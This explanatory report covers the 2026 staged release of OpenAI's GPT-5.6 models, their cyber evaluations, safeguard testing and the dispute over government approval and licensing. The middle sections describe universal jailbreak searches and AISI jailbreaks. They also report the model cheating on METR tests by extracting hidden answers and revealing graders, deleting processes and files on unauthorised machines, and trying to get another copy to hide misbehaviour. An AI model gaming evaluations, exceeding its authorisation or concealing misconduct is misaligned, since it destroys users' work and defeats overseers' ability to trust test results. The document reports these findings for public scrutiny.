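OpenAI ran these tests with reduced safeguards, so the scores show what the models can do, not what an ordinary customer could get from them. The ExploitGym row also somewhat overstates Sol's lead, because Sol had six hours to reach 33.7%, while GPT-5.5 had two hours to reach 15.1%. With a two-hour limit, Sol scored 24.9%. OpenAI called this almost double GPT-5.5's score, but it is about two-thirds higher.

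The test results partly support the anonymous sources who described GPT-5.6 as "Mythos-like." On ExploitBench, the only test in the table with scores for Anthropic's models, Sol came within a point of Mythos Preview and 4.5 points below Mythos 5. The blogger thezvi concluded from the preview card, in *GPT-5.6*, that Sol was a substantial improvement on GPT-5.5 but still short of Mythos. The case for restricting Luna is much weaker, because it scored below GPT-5.5 on three of the four hacking tests and the public could use GPT-5.5 during the two weeks Luna was restricted.

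### Chromium, Firefox and the Critical level

The Critical level concerns flaws that nobody has found yet, so tests on known flaws reveal little about it. OpenAI therefore had Sol look for new flaws in widely used, well-defended software, including the browsers Chromium (the open-source basis of Chrome) and Firefox. Sol had a lot of computing power and could pursue many lines of investigation in parallel for days. OpenAI counted a crash only as a lead. For stronger credit, Sol needed a result that others could reproduce and proof of impact controlled by a separate checking system.

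Sol found real bugs, traced their causes and in some cases gained limited control over a program's memory, which is a building block of an exploit. It got further than GPT-5.5 on one flaw, where the older model had managed only a crash. But it never produced a complete working attack on any target. OpenAI thought the main obstacle was judgement, since Sol was poor at deciding which leads deserved serious work. The company therefore placed Sol below Critical and assumed that the weaker Terra and Luna were too.

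This is reasonable evidence, but it rests on Sol's failure to do something, and OpenAI acknowledged that its tests give only a lower bound on what a model can do. Better tools, longer runs or a skilled human partner might have got more out of Sol. Because a Critical model must work without human help, a model could also make an expert hacker far more productive and still not be rated Critical. Officials who worried about that kind of help would not have found OpenAI's rating very reassuring.

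Outside testers found a smaller improvement in some areas and a larger one in others. *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, by the AI security company Irregular, describes a test in which the model looks for flaws in real software and hardware. No flaws are planted, and the model is not told where to look. Sol solved 19 of 197 challenges, or just under 10%, while GPT-5.5 solved about 5% of a slightly different set. Neither solved any in the hardest category. Sol discovered serious unknown flaws, including one that let users of a common database change and delete data they were only supposed to read. But GPT-5.5 had also found the most severe ones, and Irregular judged Sol equal to or slightly better than GPT-5.5 at hacking.

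The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), the British government's counterpart to CAISI, found a clearer difference between Sol and GPT-5.5. Sol completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network in 7 of 10 attempts, and GPT-5.5 did so in 2 of 10. The institute concluded that Sol could attack at least small, poorly defended business networks once it had access and someone had told it to attack. It noted that real networks are larger and more complicated.

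### How well the safeguards held

GPT-5.6 has several layers of protection. OpenAI trained the models to refuse prohibited requests, and separate systems check conversations and can block an answer while the model is still writing it. On Sol and Terra, some of these systems monitor the model's internal activity as well as its text. OpenAI also looks for suspicious patterns across an account's conversations, and limits the most sensitive abilities to security professionals whose identity it has verified.

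OpenAI's most prominent figure for testing these layers is the 700,000 GPU hours it spent on automated searches for universal jailbreaks, which work on many different requests. GPUs are the chips that run AI models, and a single one of the type OpenAI used as its unit would need about 80 years to do this much computing. OpenAI is more concerned about universal jailbreaks than about those for a single task, because a serious cyberattack takes dozens or hundreds of exchanges with the model, and an attacker who needed a new jailbreak for each one would make slow progress.

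OpenAI took the best attack its search had found and tested it on CyberGym, a set of hacking tasks. With blocking switched off, Sol solved 83.0% of the tasks under the jailbreak and 83.6% without it, so the attack hardly reduced the model's skill. With the safeguards on, the attack succeeded on 10% of the tasks at first and on none after OpenAI made repairs. That last result applies only to this attack, and a different search might have found something else, despite the 700,000 hours OpenAI put into this one.

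In every round of testing, UK AISI found universal jailbreaks for cyber requests, often within hours, and they appeared to leave the model's abilities intact. Some worked for long tasks such as finding flaws and developing exploits. OpenAI worked to reproduce and fix each one before the launch, but the institute expected further testing to uncover similar ones. Its testers had advantages that a criminal would lack, including the exact wording of OpenAI's rules and immediate feedback on what the safeguards had flagged. Even so, these findings are much less reassuring than the automated search's result of zero.

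US officials let GPT-5.6 go ahead after a British government body had repeatedly found broad jailbreaks for it, so they can't have required a model that nobody knew how to jailbreak. Yet in June, the Commerce Department had forced Fable 5 off the market over a jailbreak that Anthropic described as narrow. Officials may have cared more about how quickly a company repaired its safeguards, or they may not have had a fixed standard.

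### METR's evaluation and the problem of cheating

METR (2026), a nonprofit research group, evaluated Sol before its release and published its findings on 26 June. It tried to measure the model's "time horizon", the length of software task it can complete half the time, based on how long the task takes a human. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) notes that the figure therefore doesn't measure how long the model can keep running.

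Sol's result depended almost entirely on how METR scored cheating, because Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same setup. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In other tasks, it hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests that would grade its work.

METR normally counts cheating as failure, which gave a time horizon of about 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours. Counting cheating as success raised the estimate above 270 hours, far beyond the range in which METR trusts its tasks. Leaving out the cheating attempts gave 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours (more than five years of full-time work). The estimates differ so much because they depend heavily on the longest tasks, which show where a model begins to fail. Without the cheating attempts, METR had no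 data for several of those tasks.

METR didn't treat any of the three figures as a reliable measurement. It relied instead on other test scores from OpenAI and on the general trend in AI. From these, it judged that Sol was not far ahead of existing models at software and research work and could not fully automate AI research. This evidence is a fairly weak basis for a conclusion, though METR was open about it.

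Cheating is a problem for anyone who tests the model, including the government, although the evaluation did not concern hacking directly. UK AISI saw Sol attempt to cheat in 12% of samples in its cyber tests, slightly less often than GPT-5.5 did. In one impossible task, Sol ran code on an outside service and set off a security alert. OpenAI's monitoring found that Sol went beyond its instructions more often than GPT-5.5 did. In one case, Sol could not find three virtual machines that a user had authorised it to delete. It shut down running processes and removed working files on three others without asking, which may have destroyed unsaved work on one of them. In July, *AI's alarming new skill* (Axios, 2026) linked Sol and an unreleased OpenAI model, which the company had been testing with reduced safeguards, to a breach at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

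METR nevertheless found the misbehaviour somewhat reassuring. It reasoned that if OpenAI could detect and report such open cheating, it would probably also notice something worse, such as a model that systematically sought power. This reasoning holds only while misbehaviour stays visible, and METR said that it might worry more about a future model that behaved much better, since that model might have learned to avoid detection. OpenAI had already reported incidents in which Sol tried to have another copy of itself conceal evidence of misbehaviour.

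METR said that it worked under a confidentiality agreement and that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the published text. It said it had not changed any conclusions as a result, but warned readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

### The government's own review

Much less is known about the government's tests. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) cites a source who said that CAISI did the testing and that OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington, where they stayed to answer questions. The Next Web's *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 to everyone after the US government signed off* (2026) also describes a review by CAISI but doesn't say what the centre tested. CAISI probably used its own methods, because the classified benchmarks that the June executive order called for were not due until August.

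Altman gave the fullest account when he spoke to CNBC (2026) on the day of the launch. He said OpenAI had worked with Lutnick, Bessent and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, who heads the ONCD. None of the three is a technical evaluator. Altman also said that government staff were "doing good work testing and red teaming these models" (red teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses), and that their technical ability had impressed him.

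When the interviewer asked whether OpenAI had had to make changes or add safeguards, Altman replied, "Yes, of course." He described a "collaborative back and forth" in which officials reported their findings and OpenAI either agreed to fix the behaviour or argued that it was good to have. He said the company made "many changes" this way. By his account, officials apparently accepted at least some of OpenAI's objections.

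Smillie pointed out that Altman did not detail the changes. Altman told CNBC that OpenAI would soon begin working with the officials on its next model. He expected that round to go more smoothly and supported government testing as long as the process was "understandable, fair, quick".

### What changed between the two system cards

Comparing the two system cards gives some idea of what the changes were. The capability results from Irregular and METR are the same in both, as is OpenAI's rating of the models. The scores for how well the models themselves refuse dangerous biology requests are also identical to three decimal places. Either OpenAI did not retrain the models during the preview, or it did not repeat those tests. The first seems more likely, since OpenAI said it could update some of its safeguards quickly without retraining.

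The final card says Sol's cyber safeguards stop roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those of earlier models, and calls this a more conservative approach. The preview card makes no such claim, which is the clearest difference between the two. OpenAI also added an option in ChatGPT and Codex to retry a blocked request on a less capable model, which suggests it expected to block a good deal of harmless work.

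The safeguards may not have become more accurate. On a deliberately difficult set of examples, OpenAI's monitoring system caught 81.6% of the dangerous cyber cases in the preview card and 80.6% in the final one. These figures are compatible with the tenfold claim if OpenAI mainly widened the range of activity it blocks, because "potentially harmful" activity can include plenty of legitimate security work. In its preview announcement, OpenAI hoped that feedback from the first users would help it reduce unnecessary blocks, but by launch it had chosen to accept more of them for the time being.

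OpenAI also tightened access to the versions with fewer restrictions. Individual security researchers now had to turn on stronger account protection, and OpenAI gave them until 1 September, in its launch announcement, to start using physical security keys or similar hardware. It also said it was taking steps to restrict access for "high-risk entities and in high-risk jurisdictions". This last change looks the most like one the government would have asked for, given the Commerce Department's concern about foreign users of Anthropic's models, though OpenAI did not say that anyone had asked for it.

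The rest of the new material in the final card is UK AISI's test results and a section on four private firms that had been attacking the safeguards since 3 June, more than three weeks before the preview. Complaints from the first customers and the firms' work may each explain some of the "many changes". The preview card already reports the 700,000 GPU hours, so OpenAI had done that testing before the preview began. The launch announcement credits "expert organizations" and "trusted partners" with helping to strengthen the safeguards during the preview. The final card omits the preview card's paragraph about the government's request, and no public document links a particular change to CAISI.

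### The missing results and the halt to CAISI's reports

Neither system card contains a result from CAISI. Neither the government nor OpenAI has published a list of the tests CAISI ran, the model versions it used, the problems it found or the score a model needed to pass, if there was one. The public can read a British government institute's assessment of GPT-5.6 in some detail, but not CAISI's, even though the US government had asked for the delay.

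This was a change from earlier practice. The system card for GPT-5.5 listed a CAISI evaluation. An earlier OpenAI post on its work with CAISI described how the centre combined ordinary software flaws with a method for hijacking an AI agent, and broke through the protections of an OpenAI product about half the time. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day and then told the public about it.

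In June 2026, however, the administration told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments of AI models. Gizmodo, summarising a Wall Street Journal report, named Cairncross as one of the officials who gave the instruction. CAISI was expected to keep testing models and sharing its findings within the government. On 30 June, four days into the limited preview, Senator Ted Budd raised the reports of a halt in a letter to Cairncross and OSTP director Michael Kratsios (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). Both men ran White House offices that had asked OpenAI for the limited preview.

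The halt explains why CAISI published nothing about GPT-5.6, but it doesn't fully explain OpenAI's silence, since the company could have summarised the findings as it had before. The government may have asked it not to, or OpenAI may have preferred to leave them out. Keeping some details secret is reasonable, because an exact description of a jailbreak helps attackers, and OpenAI withheld parts of its own safeguards report for that reason. But UK AISI's findings show that a tester can describe how serious a weakness is without explaining how to use it.

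The halt was one of several setbacks for CAISI in 2026. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that the White House removed CAISI's new head, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days in April, and that in May the Commerce Department deleted a section of its website about the testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. In August, when CAISI still had no permanent director, the Democratic congressman Ro Khanna (2026) asked the department to justify by 1 September these decisions and the block on publication.

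## The reported approval, the White House denial and the public release

On Tuesday 7 July 2026, one anonymous source told Axios that the Trump administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for a broad launch of GPT-5.6. OpenAI announced that night that the models would go on general release on Thursday 9 July. A White House official then disputed the report, saying that OpenAI had never needed permission, and the launch went ahead as scheduled. Neither side has published a letter, order or email about the decision, so the only available evidence is a few statements and OpenAI's actions.

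### The night of 7 July

Axios broke the story under the headline "Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6". It described its source only as "familiar with the situation", so the person could have worked at OpenAI, in the government or elsewhere. The source said the approval came after further tests by CAISI and meetings between the company and officials.

Axios wrote that the source "confirmed" the news on Tuesday. The word suggests that its reporters had already heard it elsewhere. The government may have given the go-ahead that day or some days earlier. Axios didn't report who gave it or in what form.

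OpenAI announced the launch in a short post on X late on Tuesday night. An Agence France-Presse (AFP) report, Oman Observer's *OpenAI to launch new model after US freeze*, quotes the post: "GPT-5.6 Sol, along with Terra and Luna, will launch publicly this Thursday." OpenAI added that it was expanding the preview worldwide immediately, but gave no further details. The quoted text does not mention the government. Altman followed with "GPT-5.6 Sol launches Thursday! Happy building", according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Readies GPT-5.6 Launch as White House Lifts Restriction Request*. PYMNTS dates OpenAI's post and the Axios story to Wednesday 8 July, probably because both appeared late in the evening.

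Axios seems to have published before OpenAI did. Axios updated its story after OpenAI confirmed the Thursday date, according to an editor's note. Stan, whose article for The Next Web relied on Axios, wrote that OpenAI had not set a public date, perhaps because Stan was working from the earlier version. The scoop may have hurried OpenAI into announcing that night, but it probably did not determine the launch date, because OpenAI had another new product ready for the same Thursday.

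### Which outlets had their own information

By Wednesday morning the story had spread worldwide, under headlines such as *OpenAI gets permission to roll out GPT-5.6 to the public* (Moon, 2026) on the technology site Engadget. The number of reports adds very little to the evidence, because Reuters and AFP, the two news agencies whose versions other outlets reprinted or rewrote, both attributed the reported approval to Axios. Politis' *OpenAI to Launch GPT-5.6 on Thursday After US-Requested Delay* notes that the White House and the Commerce Department did not immediately respond to Reuters. AFP had asked both of them, as well as OpenAI, for comment on the Axios report. If either news agency had found a second source, it would presumably have mentioned one.

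Outlets disagreed about who had approved the launch, even when they cited the same story. Many named the Commerce Department, including Standard in *OpenAI to Launch GPT-5.6 After US Security Review* (2026), which draws on Reuters; The Decoder in *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 launches Thursday after a delay forced by the U.S. government*; and The News International in *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 goes public Thursday after US standoff* (2026). The updated Axios story credits "the Trump administration" with the approval and mentions the Commerce Department only as the home of CAISI and the source of the ban on Anthropic's models.

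Axios probably first wrote that the US Commerce Department had approved the launch, then changed this to say that the administration had given a green light. The best evidence is a Chinese news item, Sina's *特朗普政府解除对OpenAI的GPT 5.6的限制* (2026), stamped 11:37 on 8 July, which was 11:37 on Tuesday night in Washington if the timestamp is in Beijing time. Its headline is a literal translation of Axios's, and its text says that the Commerce Department had approved a broad launch of OpenAI's "advanced" GPT-5.6 model. This is very close to Axios's updated opening sentence except for the approver and the verb. The editor's note doesn't mention such a change. It is possible, but less likely, that several newsrooms independently assumed that an approval after tests by CAISI must have come from its parent department.

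PYMNTS attributed the approval to the White House, as did Holmberg (2026), who cited Axios in the DW article *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay*. Both seem to use "the White House" as shorthand for the whole administration. Holmberg also wrote that the White House ordered Anthropic to suspend its models in June, although the order came from the Commerce Department.

| Who gave the approval | Outlet | Where the outlet got it |
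|---|---|---|
| The Trump administration | Axios, updated version | One anonymous source |
| The Commerce Department | Standard, Politis, The Decoder, Stan, The News International | Axios |
| The Commerce Department | Sina | Unnamed reports, probably Axios |
| The Trump administration | Oman Observer, Quartz on 8 July | Axios |
| The White House | Holmberg, PYMNTS | Axios |
| "US government leadership" | Smillie on 9 July | OpenAI |
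| The Trump administration | The Next Web on 9 July | CNBC |

Who approved the release matters because the White House offices and the Commerce Department had different powers and had played different roles. If the ONCD and the OSTP, the White House offices that had requested the limited preview, told OpenAI to proceed, they were ending their own request. Approval from Commerce would look more like a regulator's decision, because the department had used export controls against Anthropic four weeks earlier and OpenAI had reason to fear the same.

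Bloomberg reported separate information on 9 July, when Smillie wrote that the public release was happening after OpenAI "said it received a green light from US government leadership". This is stronger evidence than the Axios source because it attributes the claim to OpenAI rather than to an anonymous person. Still, Bloomberg did not quote OpenAI directly, and "leadership" could mean Lutnick, the White House or several people.

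### The White House statement

Axios later added a reply from an unnamed White House official to its story. Axios did not say when the reply arrived, but it was probably later on Wednesday, since the first reports that day did not include it.

According to Axios, the official disputed that the administration had given OpenAI a "green light", approval or clearance. "No such permission is required or granted," the official said in a statement, adding that the timing and scope of each release "rest entirely with the companies". The official cited the June executive order, saying it bars any mandatory federal licensing or preclearance of AI models, but the order says only that its section on frontier models does not authorise such a requirement. The official also said that any testing or meetings with government experts are voluntary.

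The official denied only that meeting government experts and letting them test models amounts to permission. The remark about voluntary meetings implies that companies do both. Summaries saying that the White House denied any role in the release therefore overstate what the official said.

The two quoted phrases are also general. Neither mentions OpenAI or describes what officials told the company that week, and the official used the present tense, as one would for a standing policy. Officials can tell a company to go ahead even when the law does not require it to ask, so the lack of a legal requirement does not show that the administration gave no permission. The quoted words do not rule out that an official told OpenAI to go ahead.

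The claim that timing and scope rest entirely with the companies is hard to reconcile with recent events. The request to OpenAI concerned both when the public could have the models and who could have them before that. Anthropic had also withdrawn two models worldwide in June because of a Commerce Department directive. The official could reply that the directive restricted exports and did not regulate releases, but Anthropic's customers lost access to the models either way.

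The denial had little effect on the coverage. On launch day, Quartz (2026) reported as fact that the administration had approved a broad release. The Next Web did much the same, citing CNBC. Neither article mentioned the White House's denial.

### The launch on 9 July

On Thursday OpenAI said in a post, reproduced by the marketing company Avenue Z, that the three models were "starting to roll out now in ChatGPT, Codex, and the API". The limited preview had covered Codex and the API, so adding ChatGPT brought the models to ordinary users.

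OpenAI also released ChatGPT Work, an agent that uses GPT-5.6 to gather material from a person's connected apps and files and turn it into documents, spreadsheets and presentations. It launched first in the Mac and Windows apps for users on every tier, with a web version to follow. Axios repeated its June account that OpenAI had staggered the release "per a U.S. government request", and its launch story did not say that the government had approved the models.

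Two early users quoted in that story had tested GPT-5.6 before the general release. Pietro Schirano, chief executive of MagicPath AI, wrote that he had tested it "for months", so at least one outsider apparently had it well before the limited preview. Theo Browne, who runs the chatbot platform T3 Chat, described how frustrating it was "when we lost access to 5.6". Browne did not say when or why that happened, but the government's request may have led OpenAI to withdraw the model from people who already had it, as well as delay it for everyone else.

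GPT-5.6 was well regarded. Some testers found it more reliable than Anthropic's Fable 5 for everyday work but thought Fable 5 had more raw intelligence. Fable 5 had been back on sale worldwide since 1 July, and the government would have had difficulty explaining why it had let that model return but was keeping GPT-5.6 from the public. Meta and SpaceXAI also released updated models that week, so each further day of delay would have put OpenAI at some disadvantage.

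### Whether OpenAI ever said "approved"

OpenAI is not known to have publicly described the launch as approved. It announced dates and products in its posts of 7 and 9 July. In its 26 June statement, it had mentioned only a "request" from the government and did not say what would have to happen before broader availability.

Altman did use the word "approving" in June, in a message to staff that *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns* (McNeal, 2026) relayed from The Information. But the message was private, and the word referred to approving customers during the preview, not the general release.

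News outlets described Altman's CNBC interview on launch day in very different terms. Quartz wrote that he had said the approval process involved Lutnick, Bessent and Cairncross, but it did not put "the approval process" in quotation marks, so the phrase may be Quartz's own. The PYMNTS headline, *OpenAI Debuts New Model Following Input From US Government*, suggests that the government only gave advice. Altman's quoted words fall somewhere between the two. He spoke of a "collaborative back and forth" and predicted that things would go more smoothly "our next time through", which suggests a procedure, though not necessarily one that ends in a decision.

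OpenAI had good reasons to be vague. It would have contradicted the White House if it had said publicly that the government approved GPT-5.6, and it would have helped establish a practice that it had said should not become the default. But saying that it had decided alone might have annoyed officials whose cooperation it wanted for the next model. That OpenAI didn't use the word "approved" is therefore weak evidence that no approval took place.

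### Approval, a withdrawn request or no objection

The simplest explanation is that officials approved the launch. This fits the Axios source's account and Bloomberg's report that OpenAI spoke of a green light. It also fits the events of June, when Lutnick warned Altman about going ahead without sign-off, and OpenAI sent officials a list of customers and waited for feedback. If officials expected a say in which companies could use the model, they presumably expected a say in its public release too.

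Nobody has named the person who reportedly approved GPT-5.6's release, and the outlets disagreed about which department was responsible. Lutnick ended the controls on Anthropic's models in a letter and then used the word "approve" in a post on X. No comparable letter or post about GPT-5.6 is known. If the administration formally approved OpenAI's launch, it was unusually quiet about the decision and then denied it.

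Another possibility is that the government withdrew its earlier request. PYMNTS's headline describes the news this way, and even Axios's headline, which refers to lifting restrictions, fits a withdrawn request better than a formal approval. OpenAI had always said that it limited the preview because officials asked it to, so it could go ahead once they stopped asking. This would also explain why OpenAI began expanding the preview globally on Tuesday night, two days before the launch. Officials could hardly have kept checking customers one at a time during a global expansion, so those checks had probably ended or loosened by then.

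A withdrawn request would also fit the White House denial well, because a government that stops asking a company to wait has not given it permission. But no official has said the request was withdrawn, and the White House official's quoted remarks do not mention the request. Perhaps nobody needed to withdraw it. The government had asked for a restricted release before a wider one, and OpenAI said in June that officials supported its plans for a broad launch as long as the additional testing raised no concerns. On those terms, the request would have lapsed when the tests ended without a serious problem.

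The White House's account is closest to the idea that OpenAI decided alone once officials had raised no objection. AInauten's news digest *OpenAI launches new system the Trump administration initially put on a leash* reports that OpenAI said the government had raised no objections to the wider launch. The digest summarizes someone else's reporting, so the exact words may not be OpenAI's. It also reports the White House as saying that no "formal" approval was required. That qualification would leave room for informal approval, but it does not appear in the words Axios quoted.

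The date supports this explanation to some extent. Stan called GPT-5.6 the first frontier model that a leading American lab had released on the government's schedule rather than its own. But the launch came at about the time Altman had hoped for when he spoke to staff in June, and ChatGPT Work must have taken longer than two days to prepare. OpenAI was evidently planning for early July before the Axios source spoke, and the government finished its review in time. OpenAI also had its own reasons to be careful. According to Quartz, Altman told CNBC that a company offering broad access to powerful models has to be sure its safety claims are true, or "the world is going to get uncomfortable very fast".

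The claim that OpenAI decided alone is the weak point. OpenAI had accepted a preview for about 20 organisations when it wanted many more. If the officials' opinion had not mattered, it could have ignored the customer checks or launched in June. By holding back its main product until officials had no more objections, OpenAI gave them something close to a veto, regardless of their legal authority.

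The vetting of customers is also what the White House statement explains least well. On 26 June the Associated Press described the preview's partners as approved by the Trump administration, and the White House's comment that day did not dispute it. The official's July statement is consistent with this only if OpenAI freely chose to send its list to the government and follow the answers. That may be correct in law, but it poorly describes the position OpenAI was in two weeks after the government had forced a rival's models off the market. WIRED had already remarked in *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here's Why You Can't Use Them* that such cooperation did not seem all that voluntary.

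The accounts from the Axios source and the White House official could still both be literally true if they describe the same conversation differently. For example, a senior official might have told OpenAI at the end of the tests that the government had no remaining concerns and would not ask it to wait any longer. OpenAI's staff would naturally call that a green light. A White House lawyer could also accurately say that nobody had granted permission, since the official had signed nothing and had no licence to give.

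The most likely account is roughly that the government asked OpenAI to wait, OpenAI agreed, officials let it know by 7 July that they were satisfied, and OpenAI went ahead on a date it had roughly planned. That combines parts of all three explanations. The evidence that officials gave some kind of go-ahead is fairly good, because Axios and Bloomberg reported it separately and OpenAI's behaviour is consistent with it. There is much less evidence about who gave it. A message from Lutnick's department would strengthen the case for calling it an approval, while one from the ONCD or the OSTP would suggest that officials were ending their request to wait.

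### Whether the launch had conditions

No conditions on the launch are known. The Axios source mentioned none, and OpenAI announced none. Altman's "many changes" came before the release, and he did not say whether officials had required any of them. OpenAI could have promised the government something privately, such as early access to its next model, but nobody has reported such a promise.

Much more is known about the terms for Anthropic, which published its commitments and made a specific repair that the government could check. According to the technology site Techopedia, CAISI verified the success rate of Anthropic's new classifier. OpenAI has not identified any comparable fault that it had to repair before launch.

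If OpenAI accepted conditions, they do not seem to have limited the launch much. OpenAI released all three models at once, including Sol, and had already begun to widen access outside the United States. Quartz reported that Mythos 5, the Anthropic model to which anonymous sources had compared GPT-5.6, was still restricted to a small group of American organisations on the day of the release. Axios wrote that OpenAI's technical experts had stayed in Washington to answer any questions. This suggests that contact continued after the go-ahead, but Axios did not present their stay as a government demand.

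Reports at the time also claimed that OpenAI had offered the government a 5% stake. Smillie wrote that Altman appeared to push back in the CNBC interview, saying that there were "a lot of inaccuracies", while Quartz wrote that he had confirmed that talks about a possible government shareholding were continuing. Neither Smillie nor Quartz connected those talks with the release of GPT-5.6, but the talks gave Altman another reason to speak warmly of the officials he had been dealing with.

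## Whether the process amounted to licensing

When GPT-5.6 was released publicly, commentators had been arguing for almost four weeks about whether the government was licensing AI models without a law that allowed it. The argument began with the case of Anthropic. On 13 June Transformer wrote that the administration had "effectively established a licensing regime", since it could and would force a model it thought too dangerous off the market. At first it was unclear whether this policy applied to the whole industry or only to one company. Lee (2026), in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*, thought the request to OpenAI had answered that question. In October, Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, was still writing about a de facto licensing system.

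### The legal meaning of a licence

Licensing in law requires a rule that forbids people to do something until an authority permits it, and a penalty for anyone who goes ahead without permission. Driving without a licence, for example, is an offence even if the person drives well. Under most licensing systems, applicants also know what standard they have to meet and can appeal against a refusal.

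Commerce's directive to Anthropic had both essential parts, though only for foreign users. The limited preview of GPT-5.6 had neither on paper.

| | Anthropic, 12 to 30 June | OpenAI, 26 June to 9 July |
|---|---|---|
| Duty to get permission | Yes, before any foreign national used either model | None in any known law or order |
| Who could give it | The Commerce Department | Unclear |
| Penalty for going ahead | Civil and criminal penalties | None known |
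| Published criteria | None | None |
| Way to challenge a refusal | A lawsuit against the directive | No formal decision to challenge |

As far as anyone knows, OpenAI would have broken no law by releasing GPT-5.6 to everyone on 26 June. Commerce could have responded with a letter like the one it sent Anthropic, and OpenAI would then have risked penalties if it kept serving foreign users. Those penalties would have been for disobeying the letter, not for launching without permission.

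OpenAI's customer list comes closer to the legal definition than the public release does, because the company apparently waited for the government's answer before giving each customer access. Quartz noted that this went beyond the voluntary review in the June executive order. There is less evidence that officials approved the public release.

### The case that it was licensing in practice

When the president signed the June executive order, former Trump adviser Dean Ball argued that its voluntary testing programme was really compulsory preapproval. In *What Should Be Done*, an essay in his newsletter Hyperdimensional, he wrote that events had proved him right. His main complaint was that nobody, including the administration, knew the requirements. He predicted that officials would refuse every general release until they had a safety standard. Ball disclosed that he was going to work for OpenAI,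 which gave him an interest in the matter. *What Should Be Done* (2026), published by the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, also makes the licensing case, but it is the opening of Ball's essay and adds no separate argument.

Ball's prediction was wrong. The government lifted the controls on Fable 5 four days after the essay appeared, and GPT-5.6 went public nine days after that, although officials had published no standard. In *The Once And Future Fable #5*, the blogger thezvi agreed with most of Ball's description but expected the White House to let the models through after some delay, because holding them back would be too painful. Ball's claim that officials were deciding which models the public could have can still be true even if they approve some.

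Jonathan Iwry, a fellow at the Wharton Accountable AI Lab, told Fortune that the government was "repurposing existing legal authorities into what is effectively a backdoor licensing regime". Roytburg and Nolan quoted him in their article on GPT-5.6, but he had made the remark earlier. The remark fits Anthropic's case better, because the government used a legal power against Anthropic but only made a request to OpenAI.

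Adam Conner connected the two cases in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published in August by the Center for American Progress, a progressive think tank. He conceded that no single step created a licensing regime but argued that the steps together amounted to one. On his account, OpenAI agreed to the government's request after seeing what had happened to Anthropic, so the export controls worked as an implicit threat to every other developer. Conner overstated the evidence when he wrote that the green light reported by Axios had formalised government approval. Nobody has produced a formal decision, and the White House denied making one.

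The government's own defence of the Anthropic directive is good evidence for Conner's main point. A senior White House official told Politico that export controls were "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us", according to IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*. David Sacks similarly claimed that Anthropic had refused to repair or withdraw the model. Both meant to show that the government had been patient, but their account also shows that the last developer to refuse such a request had lost its two best models. OpenAI received its own request within two weeks. The law firm HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026) advised businesses that the framework might be voluntary on its face, but that the threat of sudden export controls made it risky not to take part.

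The threat probably doesn't explain all of OpenAI's cooperation. The company began showing GPT-5.6 to officials in late May, when no developer had reason to expect an export ban. The effect of Anthropic's experience is easier to see in the terms OpenAI accepted a month later, which were much stricter than it had anticipated. No official is reported to have explicitly threatened OpenAI with export controls.

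The legal scholar J. Benton Heath had a different explanation for why companies would cooperate. He gave it in Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State*, written after the June executive order but before the directive to Anthropic. A chokepoint is a place in a network that others must pass through, so whoever controls it can reward friends and punish enemies. Heath argued that the big developers could gain from controlling one jointly with the White House, because they would help write the rules and choose the trusted partners, and smaller rivals would struggle to catch up. He also worried that models might stay restricted to trusted partners indefinitely, since the order sets no time limit.

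The GPT-5.6 case gives Heath's theory little support so far. OpenAI wanted far more customers than it got, complained in public and left the partner stage after 13 days. Fear of the government explains that behaviour better than hope of gaining a privileged position. But Heath may be right in the long run, because a company that can send a team of engineers to Washington will find informal review easier to handle than a start-up will.

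### The replies to the licensing argument

The administration replied that the June executive order disclaims any licensing requirement. This is true of section 3 of the order, which gave officials no power to stop GPT-5.6. But the order's wording is little evidence of how officials behaved, and ten days after Trump signed it, Commerce used another law to impose a licence requirement on Anthropic.

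OpenAI also called its participation voluntary. In a post on X on 26 June, which Conner quotes, Altman called the limited preview "bad news" and said it had replaced "the open access launch we were planning on". OpenAI had talked the same day about choosing a phased release, but Altman's post suggests that without the request anyone could have used the models immediately. OpenAI's compliance was voluntary in the sense that no order compelled it, but the company gave up a planned launch because officials asked, and it had good reason to fear what might happen if it refused.

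The restriction was also short, as the public waited only 13 days. *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 after US government approval* (Stan, 2026) described GPT-5.6 as the first American frontier model cleared through a government access process. The length of the delay bears on how much harm the process did, but less on what kind of power the government used, because a process can be licensing even if approval takes only two weeks.

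A better reply to the critics is that one order and one request, made by different parts of the government, were not yet a system. A CNBC report of 17 July, reprinted as *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), made that reply harder to defend. Two people familiar with the matter told CNBC that the administration was now dictating which companies could use the latest models. A White House official said that the White House does not provide approvals for private companies' releases.

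The government's power over GPT-5.6 was closer to an informal veto than to a licensing power. OpenAI acted as though it needed clearance, although it had no legal duty to ask for it.

### What law could support a hold on a release

A president can instruct federal agencies but needs a statute to impose new duties on private companies. Heath pointed out that the June executive order invokes no statute, and he expected the courts to block any compulsory permit scheme without a plausible statutory basis. Days later, the Commerce Department used the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 against Anthropic.

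Brian Egan, a former legal adviser at the National Security Council and the State Department, analyzed the directive soon after it was issued. His paper, *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026), called the order's breadth unprecedented. Commerce's earlier letters had usually concerned particular Chinese buyers that might be involved in weapons of mass destruction, while this one covered every foreign national in the world. According to the Harvard Law Review, Lutnick's letter also cited a provision of the act on "interim controls" for emerging technology essential to national security.

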